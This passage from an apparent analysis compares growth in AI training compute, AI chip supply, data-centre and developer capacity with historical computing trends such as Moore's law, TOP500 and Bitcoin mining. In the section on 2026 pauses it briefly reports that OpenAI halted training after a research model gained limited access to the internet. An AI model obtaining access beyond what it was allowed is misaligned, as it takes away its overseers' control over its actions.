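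Both models fit the idea of a pause better than the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and the analysis of Mythos attributes much of its improvement to larger or better pretraining. But neither company has said how it divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A run could be the largest ever because its post-training had grown, so it's also too early to judge You's forecast about pretraining runs of 10²⁷ FLOP.

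A shortage of physical capacity doesn't fully explain why no known run has kept to the trend. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could train more than 20 copies of GPT-4 in a month. The trend for December 2025 was 84 times GPT-4, so a run of that size would have taken the whole site about four months. In November 2026 the largest known site had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40% utilisation, it would need nearly six months to reach the 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP predicted for December. Such a run is possible but would leave the site with no capacity for anything else.

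### Why the published growth rate has hardly changed

The main weakness of the fivefold rate on Epoch AI's dashboard is the institute's limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025, which it acknowledges in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rate therefore depends mostly on older runs and is weak evidence that growth continued at the same pace in 2026.

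Even with complete data, a slowdown would take a long time to show. Suppose the data contained one frontier model every six months, with compute growing fivefold a year for five years and then twofold a year for 18 months. A trend line fitted to all the models would still show growth of 4.3-fold a year, within Epoch AI's interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. If the last three models were missing because their developers had disclosed nothing, the line would show fivefold growth.

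Epoch AI's summary of key findings still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it links to datasets launched as late as September 2026. If Grok 4 were still the largest in December 2026, the compute used in the largest run would have grown only 2.3-fold a year since GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra probably used more, but it has no published FLOP estimate. The summary may also be out of date, since its data-centre record is less than half the one on the dashboard.

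Counting large models would be less sensitive to a single record than tracking the largest training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 if trends continued. It projected about ten if investment stalled after developers had completed the clusters already under construction. A count at the end of 2026 could distinguish these cases, but only if outsiders can estimate the compute of most new models. Epoch AI's count includes only publicly known models, and those can appear long after training ends.

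### Final runs, experiments and users

GPT-5 suggests that the largest training run's share of a developer's computing can change quickly. If that share were fixed, the growth of the largest run would matter less. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, the final training run for its main model shrank. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

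OpenAI's 2024 accounts, as journalists reported them, also cover the cost of serving users. The company spent about $1.8 billion on inference, on top of the $5 billion of R&D compute of which Denain and Wu attribute 9.6% to final runs. As shares of the $6.8 billion total:

| Use of compute, OpenAI 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
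| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The split between research and inference is approximate. The reports relied on documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI was spreading part of its research costs over two years. The inference figure also presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

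Anthropic spent a larger share of its compute budget on inference a year later. Epoch AI puts its 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, or 40% of the total. These figures are based on the company's own "optimistic" projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI derived the inference cost from revenue and profit margin.

For developers like these, total computing capacity may now be a better measure of growth than the largest run. It includes the experiments and reinforcement learning that have produced much of the recent progress, and it doesn't jump when one company releases an unusually large model. Outsiders can also check it in more than one way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes two kinds of estimates of OpenAI's capacity, one based on the electrical power of its data centres and the other on its spending on cloud computing.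 The two differ by only 6% for the end of 2025, but the spending estimate is about a third higher for the end of 2024.

By the power method, OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. This is slower than the fivefold trend for training runs but four times as fast as Moore's law. Total capacity is also an imperfect measure because it rises when a company gains customers, even if the company does no more research. The total also depends on whether it includes chips that cloud companies use to run a developer's models for their own customers. Epoch AI says this choice can change the estimates by 10–25%.

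### The pauses of 2026

In late 2026 developers also began to delay large runs on safety grounds. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and smaller-scale research would continue.

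Interruptions of this length have little effect on the trend. At fivefold growth a year, six weeks is worth a factor of

5^(6/52) ≈ 1.2

and the 11 days of OpenAI's pause are worth about 1.05. A six-week gap at any point since GPT-4 would lower the average growth to December 2026 from 5.0-fold a year to 4.8-fold. Most estimates of a single model's compute are far less precise than that. The effect could be smaller still, because data centres keep adding chips while a run waits. A developer that starts six weeks late can use the extra chips, and the resulting model may be later than planned without being any smaller for its date.

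## Growth in the world's supply of AI chips and data centres

Data centres can add chips only as fast as manufacturers supply them. Chip makers rarely publish sales figures, so outsiders estimate the world's supply, mainly from company accounts. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s from 2022 to the end of 2025.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. This revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits the revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors. To estimate how many chips were sold, it then divides each part by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts' figures.

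In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips. At $37,000 each, that is about 300,000 chips. Roughly 70% of the quarter fell in 2024, so Nvidia sold about 210,000 chips by the end of that year. Epoch AI's own figure is 201,000.

Nvidia has only once released figures that outsiders can use to check Epoch AI's estimates of its chip shipments. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million Blackwell chips, not counting sales to China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. Because a Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, Huang's figures imply about 8% more computing power than the estimate.

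The evidence on other makers is weaker. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by working out Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and dividing it by the estimated cost of making a TPU plus Broadcom's margin. For Huawei it relies on analysts. It is least confident about Amazon, which has disclosed little beyond a total for one chip, Trainium2. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold either side of the central estimate. An error of the same percentage every year, such as a price estimate that is always 10% too high, changes the total but not the growth rate.

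### What H100-equivalents leave out

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. An A100 from 2020 counts as 0.32 H100s and Google's TPU v7 as 2.3. A Blackwell chip counts as 2.5, more than the 2.3 for a B200 sold on its own, because Nvidia rates the chips in its large rack systems 10% faster.

Computing power can grow much faster than the number of chips. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their total computing power doubled because more of them were powerful models.

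Peak speed is a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can train a model, but a poorer guide to inference, because a chip generating text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly and often waits for data instead of calculating. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because its arithmetic is no faster, but it has more memory and can read it faster. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 GB and 4.8 terabytes a second for the H200, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists 80 GB and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100. When memory speed is the bottleneck, an H200 can produce up to 43% more text in the same time.

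The links between chips matter too. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB at 8 bits per parameter, so no single chip can hold it. Nvidia's fastest links connect H100s in groups of eight, which hold 640 GB in total, and most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, which hold about 13,000 GB. A model of this size fits in one Blackwell rack, but on H100s it has to be split across groups connected by a slower network.

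Because the conversion uses 8-bit speeds, it also undercounts the B200 by almost half for models that work well at 4 bits. The H100 can't calculate with 4-bit numbers, while a B200 reaches 9,000 teraFLOP/s with them, 4.5 times the H100's best speed.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, described briefly in its *AI chips*, takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Jason Li, used the index to estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, doubling every 5.5 months. Capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold, doubling every 8.7 months. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

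Agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks, depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and an agent's request as 25,000 or even 128,000 tokens of input for the same output. The model has to keep intermediate results for all these tokens in memory while it writes. Racks of 72 chips suit such work especially well, and by the end of 2025 the Blackwell chips that Nvidia sells in this form made up about 40% of world supply. The 4.6-fold figure probably reflects the move to these racks, so it may not last once most chips are in them. It also has little bearing on training. But it is a real improvement in the technology that counting H100-equivalents misses.

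### Why the doubling time went from seven months to nine

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October, Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* put growth at 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Both rates describe the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, although Epoch AI called this "total available computing capacity" in its January summary.

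The January and October estimates differ mainly in their starting dates. Only the January estimate includes the surge in 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, as Nvidia increased production of the H100. In the example below, annual sales grow sixfold once and 2.5-fold every year after that. The installed base is the sum of all sales so far, assuming no chips are retired.

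| Year | Sales | Growth in sales | Installed base | Growth in installed base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 6.0-fold | 7 | 7.0-fold |
| 3 | 15 | 2.5-fold | 22 | 3.1-fold |
| 4 | 37.5 | 2.5-fold | 59.5 | 2.7-fold |
| 5 | 93.8 | 2.5-fold | 153.3 | 2.6-fold |
| 6 | 234.4 | 2.5-fold | 387.6 | 2.5-fold |

Sales grow 37.5-fold from year 1 to year 4, an average of 3.3-fold a year. This is the same as the January estimate, although sales don't grow at that rate in any single year.

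Epoch AI's January data show the same effect. The table gives growth rates from lines fitted to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates up to the third quarter of 2025, leaving out the incomplete quarters at both ends.

| Makers included | Growth per year since the second quarter of 2022 | Growth per year since the first quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Nvidia and Google only | 3.6-fold | 2.9-fold |

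Including the incomplete quarters lowers the top left figure to 3.4-fold, close to the published 3.3-fold. Starting the calculation in 2024 lowers it to 2.7-fold even without newer data, so the sales that Epoch AI added between January and October account for little of the change.

The second row of the table leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei because Epoch AI's figures for them begin only in 2024, which makes their chips seem to appear all at once. In Epoch AI's own table, these companies account for 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. Epoch AI nevertheless thought the effect on the growth rate was minimal, because they made less than 10% of chips in early 2024. Leaving them out makes the slowdown after 2023 smaller but doesn't remove it.

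The installed base reacts to such a surge more slowly than sales do. In year 3 of the example, sales grow 2.5-fold and the installed base 3.1-fold, because the base is still small compared with annual sales. The two rates then converge. The pattern was similar in 2025, when, by Epoch AI's estimates, the installed base tripled and sales of new computing power grew 2.7-fold. The base would also keep growing for a while if sales stopped increasing. In the example, it would still grow 1.6-fold in year 7 if sales stayed at their year 6 level.

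Two simplifications in these estimates affect the size of the installed base more than its growth. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but chips sold before 2024 make up only about 8% of the total, so removing them all would change it little. It also counts chips when makers sell or deliver them, which can be months before they are in use. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

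Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

A single quarter can also overstate growth. Sales growing 2.5-fold a year would rise about 26% in a typical quarter, but TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that this jump had helped to sustain the 2.5-fold rate.

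### The largest data centres and supercomputers

The computing power of the largest data centre has grown faster than chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The table shows most of the record holders, along with two sites that their owners plan to expand.

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
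| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| By November 2026 | SpaceX, Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google, Goodnight | 2,000,000 |
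| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

Colossus 2, which SpaceX acquired with xAI, is slightly ahead of the trend, but known plans fall behind the trend. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 5.9 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, while Hyperion should have 3.7 million by then. Computing power would grow 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 to Hyperion. This isn't strong evidence of a slowdown, because companies could still announce or enlarge sites that open before January 2028.

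The record for electrical power at an AI data centre has grown more slowly than the record for computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. The gap between the two growth rates implies that computing per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4-fold a year.

The record for the largest site depends on a single project and measures how many chips a company puts in one place, not how many exist. At the end of 2025, the largest site had only about 2% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. Epoch AI's data-centre survey is broader, covering 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. All the sites in the table are in the United States. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there. About 10% has gone to China. Huawei's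 site at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. It reports that performance doubled every nine months. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Hardware costs and power needs each doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, Colossus 1, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households.

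The nine-month doubling time matches Epoch AI's latest figure for chip sales, but neither figure confirms the other. Pilz and colleagues measured individual machines over six years, including 2023, while Epoch AI measured worldwide sales from 2024. The computing power of the leading machines could double every nine months while total supply grew faster or slower, because their share of the total could change.

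### How fast developers' own capacity has grown

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over several years. It gave the figures in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents, using the power each generation of chips draws and assumptions about which chips OpenAI was renting.

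| End of year | Power | Estimated H100-equivalents | Growth in power | Growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 3.0-fold | 3.7-fold |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 3.2-fold | 4.5-fold |

Computing power grew about fourfold a year. It grew faster than electrical power because newer chips do more computation per watt. The apparent acceleration in 2025 is uncertain because the 90% interval for the end of that year runs from about 1.3 million to 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

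The world's installed AI computing power tripled in 2025, but OpenAI's grew faster, so its share rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the computing power in operation at the end of that year. The leading developers could still increase their share, though not indefinitely.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
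| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| xAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together, these five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world's operating capacity if chips take three months to install. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide partly because data are missing and partly because it is unclear which chips to count, since their parent companies also use AI chips to recommend videos, choose advertisements and, in Google's case, serve cloud customers. Much of the growth in the world's supply has therefore gone to uses other than training and running frontier models.

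OpenAI expects to have capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, somewhat slower than its recent threefold annual growth. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

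Spending is an unreliable guide to capacity when prices change. Improvements in chips usually let a dollar buy more computing power, but in the first months of 2026 demand raised the hourly price of renting a GPU by about 30%. After that increase, a developer that tripled its budget would get only about 2.3 times as many hours on the same type of chip.

A developer can also expand by taking over capacity that already exists. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. The deal gave Anthropic access to computing power equal to about a quarter of what it had at the end of 2025, but did not add to the world's supply of chips.

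## Comparison with earlier growth in computing

Bremmer and Suleyman compared the growth of training compute with Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers have also tracked the price of computing, its energy efficiency, the size of the largest machines and the world's total capacity, in some cases for many decades. Each of these measures has a closer equivalent in AI than the transistor count does.

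### Transistors and chip speed

Moore's law began as a statement about cost. Putting more components on a chip made each component cheaper, but a crowded chip was more likely to fail, so at any time a certain number of components gave the lowest cost per component. Gordon Moore, head of research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He wrote that it had roughly doubled every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, his trend line rested on only five points, from 1959 to 1964.

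Annual doubling had continued up to 1975. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975), Moore divided the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. The shares below are calculated from the logarithms of his figures.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Gain | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 31% |
| Better circuit and device design | about 100-fold | 42% |

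Designers had removed most of the wasted space on a chip by then, and Moore thought better design could at most quadruple the number of components that fit. Larger chips and finer lines alone had been enough to double the number of components per chip about every 21 months. He forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) shows that transistor counts in microprocessors doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006, and that the performance of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975 to 2009. The second rate matches the popular version of Moore's law, that computing performance doubles every 18 months, but the paper points out that Moore never said this.

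AI chips have improved more slowly than PCs did. At a fixed precision of 16 bits, their speed has doubled every 2.3 years, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, gives the same doubling time at 32 bits. Speed rose faster, by 2.2-fold a year, from Nvidia's P100 to its H100 when the switch to shorter numbers and tensor cores is included. This is close to "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or 1.9-fold a year.

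### The price and energy cost of a computation

The longest record of computing prices comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007). It estimates the cost of computation from 1850 to 2006, using data on 253 devices and methods, from pencil and paper to modern computers. Nordhaus set the speed of manual arithmetic at one unit, which roughly means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds or multiplying them in 80. He measured early machines mainly by how long they took to add, and later ones first by broader measures that included memory and then by benchmark tests. His costs include the purchase price, spread over the machine's working life, and running expenses, all adjusted for inflation.

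Errors could have accumulated when Nordhaus linked several measures over such a range, so he checked the result directly. A colleague timed a Dell PC on simple additions and multiplications and found it was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the index.

Nordhaus found that the price of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, and that rapid improvement began around 1944. The last two columns below are calculated from the logarithmic rates he reported. The last row is Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips.

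| Period | Logarithmic rate per year | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.53-fold | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.44-fold | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 1.24-fold | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 2.10-fold | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.84-fold | 14 months |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 40% | 1.49-fold | 21 months |

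By this standard, the price-performance of AI chips is improving at an ordinary rate. The rate is a little below the average of 1.57-fold a year since 1945 and far below the rates of 1985–2006. Even the upper limit of Epoch AI's interval, 1.66-fold, is lower than Nordhaus's estimate for either of the last two periods. Performance per dollar has risen faster for AI chips than it did for the GPUs of 2006–2021, which improved 1.33-fold a year.

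The two series measure different things. Nordhaus priced whole computers and tested them on tasks, while Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed by its price. The US government's price index for semiconductors is closer in coverage to Epoch AI's series. Nordhaus reports that it fell 50.5% a year from 1990 to 2004, equivalent to a 1.66-fold improvement. The government's index for computers and peripherals implies an improvement of only 1.2-fold a year from 1969 to 2004. Nordhaus attributes such gaps partly to the government's focus on components instead of performance, and partly to computers doing much more than computing. The computers and peripherals index is the least suitable of the three for comparison, though AI chips would look exceptional next to it.

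The comparison is similar for energy efficiency. Koomey and colleagues divided each computer's performance, mostly taken from Nordhaus, by its measured power use at full load. They found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, an increase of 56% a year. Efficiency kept pace with performance because smaller transistors are faster and use less power. AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing* (2018) reports that the trend slowed after 2000, and that by 2015 efficiency was doubling only every 2.5 years. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips has risen 40% a year, doubling about every two years. That is faster than the 2015 rate for computers in general, but slower than the 1946–2009 average.

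### The largest machines

Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. The ranking is based on Linpack, a benchmark in which the machine solves a large system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. The leader in June 1993 reached 59.7 gigaFLOP/s (a gigaFLOP is 10⁹ FLOP). The leader in June 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ FLOP), according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The top speed thus grew 37 million-fold in 33 years, or 1.7-fold a year.

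Most of that growth came in the first 20 years. The rates below are calculated from the list's figures, including some from TOP500's *Highlights* (2014).

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | June 1993–June 2013 | 1.94-fold | 13 months |
| Fastest machine | June 2013–June 2026 | 1.38-fold | 26 months |
| All 500 machines combined | June 2013–June 2026 | 1.41-fold | 24 months |
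| Slowest machine on the list | June 2014–June 2026 | 1.28-fold | 33 months |

In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), who edit the list, date the slowdown to 2008 for the slowest machine and 2013 for the average. They examined new systems built from ordinary processors. The performance of each processor had risen steadily, by 1.45-fold a year, while the number of processors in a system had risen 1.29-fold a year until 2008 and 1.07-fold a year afterwards. Together, these rates give annual growth of 1.87-fold before 2008, close to the 1.91-fold they found for the list, and 1.55-fold afterwards, the same as for the slowest machine. The slowdown therefore came mainly from buyers enlarging their systems less quickly.

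Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, suggests why. The power draw of the most power-hungry machine had risen from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to almost 18 in 2017. Centres spent money on electricity that could have bought hardware, and a centre that reached the limit of its power supply had to put up a larger building or wait for more efficient chips. Owners also kept their machines longer, and the average time a system spent on the list had tripled since 2008. Until 2012, each new edition replaced about 190 of the 500 systems. The November 2026 edition has only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and TOP500 (2026) reports no change in the top ten since June.

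Feldman also considered a slowing of Moore's law as a possible cause. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) cites a study that gives the end of Dennard scaling as the cause. Under Dennard scaling, transistors used less power as they shrank, so a chip of a given size needed no more power than before. The processor data up to 2015 don't support a direct effect, because performance per processor kept rising at the same rate. An indirect effect is plausible, because the end of Dennard scaling made it harder to add processors without using more power.

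The performance of a group of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, which is 1.4 times as fast as the TOP500 leader grew before 2013 and 2.9 times as fast as it has grown since. Comparing only the top AI supercomputers gives a lower rate. Pilz and colleagues report that xAI's Colossus in March 2025 had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leading AI supercomputer of 2019. That is about twofold growth a year, nearly the same as for the TOP500 leader before 2013. However, Summit is an unusually high starting point, because it dates from 2018, when several machines were well above the later trend.

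The TOP500 also understates the recent growth of the largest machines, because owners choose whether to submit them. Of the top ten in June 2026, only Microsoft's Eagle, which uses Nvidia H100 chips, belongs to one of the large AI companies. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025. If each had the H100's peak of 67 teraFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, and the machine reached the same share of its peak as Eagle does, it would have scored about 9 exaFLOP/s, four times as much as LineShine. With Colossus on the list, the fastest machine's performance would have grown 1.6-fold a year since June 2013, still below the 1.94-fold a year of the previous 20 years.

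Much of the advantage of AI machines therefore comes from low-precision arithmetic. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, for example, reaches 1.8 exaFLOP/s on the standard benchmark and 16.7 on a version that allows lower precision. The rest comes from building beyond the limits that Feldman described. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, whereas Colossus already needed 300 in March 2025.

### The world's computing capacity

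Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated the computing capacity of all the world's machines in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, a 2011 paper in *Science*. They found that the capacity of general-purpose computers grew 58% a year from 1986 to 2007, doubling every 18 months. They separately counted application-specific devices, such as graphics processors and the signal-processing chips in phones. The capacity of these devices per person grew 1.8-fold a year, doubling about every 14 months.

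The installed base of AI chips tripled in 2025, growing 2.4 times as fast as general-purpose computing did in Hilbert and López's period and 1.8 times as fast as application-specific computing. The comparison favours AI because AI chips are a young product, while the earlier total included many mature ones, such as pocket calculators, which still provided about two-fifths of the world's general-purpose capacity in 1986.

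The early years of PCs are a fairer comparison. Koomey and colleagues estimate that the number of PCs in use rose from 2.1 million in 1980 to 23.1 million in 1985, or 1.6-fold a year. If the average machine also improved at the long-run PC rate of 1.59-fold a year, the total computing power of PCs grew about 2.6-fold a year. The true figure was probably lower, because Nordhaus found unusually slow progress in the 1980s and older machines remained in use. Sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the supply of AI computing power may have grown only moderately faster than that of PCs did in the early 1980s.

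The growth in the number of PCs didn't last. From 1985 to 2008 it averaged 19% a year, as the base became larger.

### Bitcoin mining

The computing power behind Bitcoin, the digital currency launched in January 2009, grew much faster than any of these. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of transactions to a public ledger. They run the data through a hash function, which turns it into an unpredictable number, and change the input until the number falls below a target. The hash rate is the total number of attempts all miners make per second.

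Nobody measures the hash rate directly, but the ledger records how hard each block was to find. The software adjusts this difficulty every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes. At a difficulty of 1, finding a block takes about 2³² attempts, so

hash rate ≈ difficulty × 2³² / 600 seconds

Bitcoin's mining difficulty was about 14,500 at the end of 2010 and about 100 billion at the end of 2015. The hash rate therefore rose about seven million times in five years, from roughly 10¹¹ to 7 × 10¹⁷ attempts per second. It grew 23-fold a year, doubling every 2.6 months. That is twice as many doublings a year as AI training compute, which grew fivefold annually, and 1.4 times as many as the tenfold annual growth that Bremmer and Suleyman claimed would produce.

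Counting from the beginning of 2010 would give an even higher rate, averaging 66-fold a year to the end of 2015. The difficulty at the start of 2010 was about 1.2, which a handful of ordinary PCs could sustain, and it rose about 12,000-fold that year. Almost any growth rate is possible from so small a base, so the later starting date gives a more useful comparison.

The growth came in bursts. The difficulty rose about 80-fold in 2011, as the currency's price soared and miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips, but less than threefold in 2012. In 2013 it rose about 400-fold. Manufacturers had begun selling chips that could only compute Bitcoin's hash function, and the price of a bitcoin had passed $1,000 by the end of November. Growth was still more than 30-fold in 2014, then fell below threefold in 2015. The Antminer S7, a mining machine of 2015, could make 4.7 trillion attempts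 per second, compared with a few hundred million for a good graphics card.

Part of the increase came from growth in miners' income. At the end of 2010, miners earned 50 bitcoins per block at about $0.30 each, or some $2,000 a day. At the end of 2015, they earned 25 per block at about $430 each, or $1.5 million a day. Their income had grown 3.7-fold a year, which is about two-fifths of the growth in the hash rate on a logarithmic scale. The remaining three-fifths came mostly from more hashing per dollar. This division is rough because miners' spending also depends on their profits and on the prices they expect. Still, it suggests that better hardware contributed a larger share of the growth in Bitcoin's hash rate than of the growth in training compute, where spending accounts for roughly 60–80%.

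Like Bitcoin mining, AI has moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to specialised circuits. But an AI chip can't be as specialised as a mining chip, because training a model involves many kinds of calculation and developers keep changing their methods. Mining machines also have little need for fast connections, since each can work alone, anywhere with cheap electricity, whereas the chips in a training run exchange data constantly. These differences made it much easier to add computing power quickly to Bitcoin than to AI.

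A developer that trains an AI model with more compute usually expects a better model. When Bitcoin miners add machines, the network raises the mining difficulty, so new bitcoins appear at about the same rate as before. The extra work makes the ledger harder to attack, but it doesn't process more transactions. Computing power can therefore grow extremely fast without a comparable increase in what it produces.

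Once miners had switched to specialised chips, growth slowed to about twofold a year over the next decade. The average from the end of 2010 to the end of 2025 was still about 4.7-fold a year, close to the growth of training compute. AI is therefore not the fastest-growing area of computing over five years, and it has no clear lead over 15 years.

### What the Moore's law comparison measures

The table compares each earlier trend with the closest AI quantity. A ratio above 1 means that AI grew faster. The last row repeats Bremmer and Suleyman's comparison, but with fivefold growth instead of their tenfold.

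| Quantity | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time | AI quantity and its yearly factor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | 1971–2006 | 1.47 | 22 months | Chip speed at 16 bits, 1.36 | 0.8 |
| PC performance | 1975–2009 | 1.59 | 18 months | Chip speed at 16 bits, 1.36 | 0.7 |
| Computing per dollar | 1945–2006 | 1.57 | 18 months | AI chips' performance per dollar, 1.49 | 0.9 |
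| Computing per dollar | 1985–1995 | 2.10 | 11 months | AI chips' performance per dollar, 1.49 | 0.5 |
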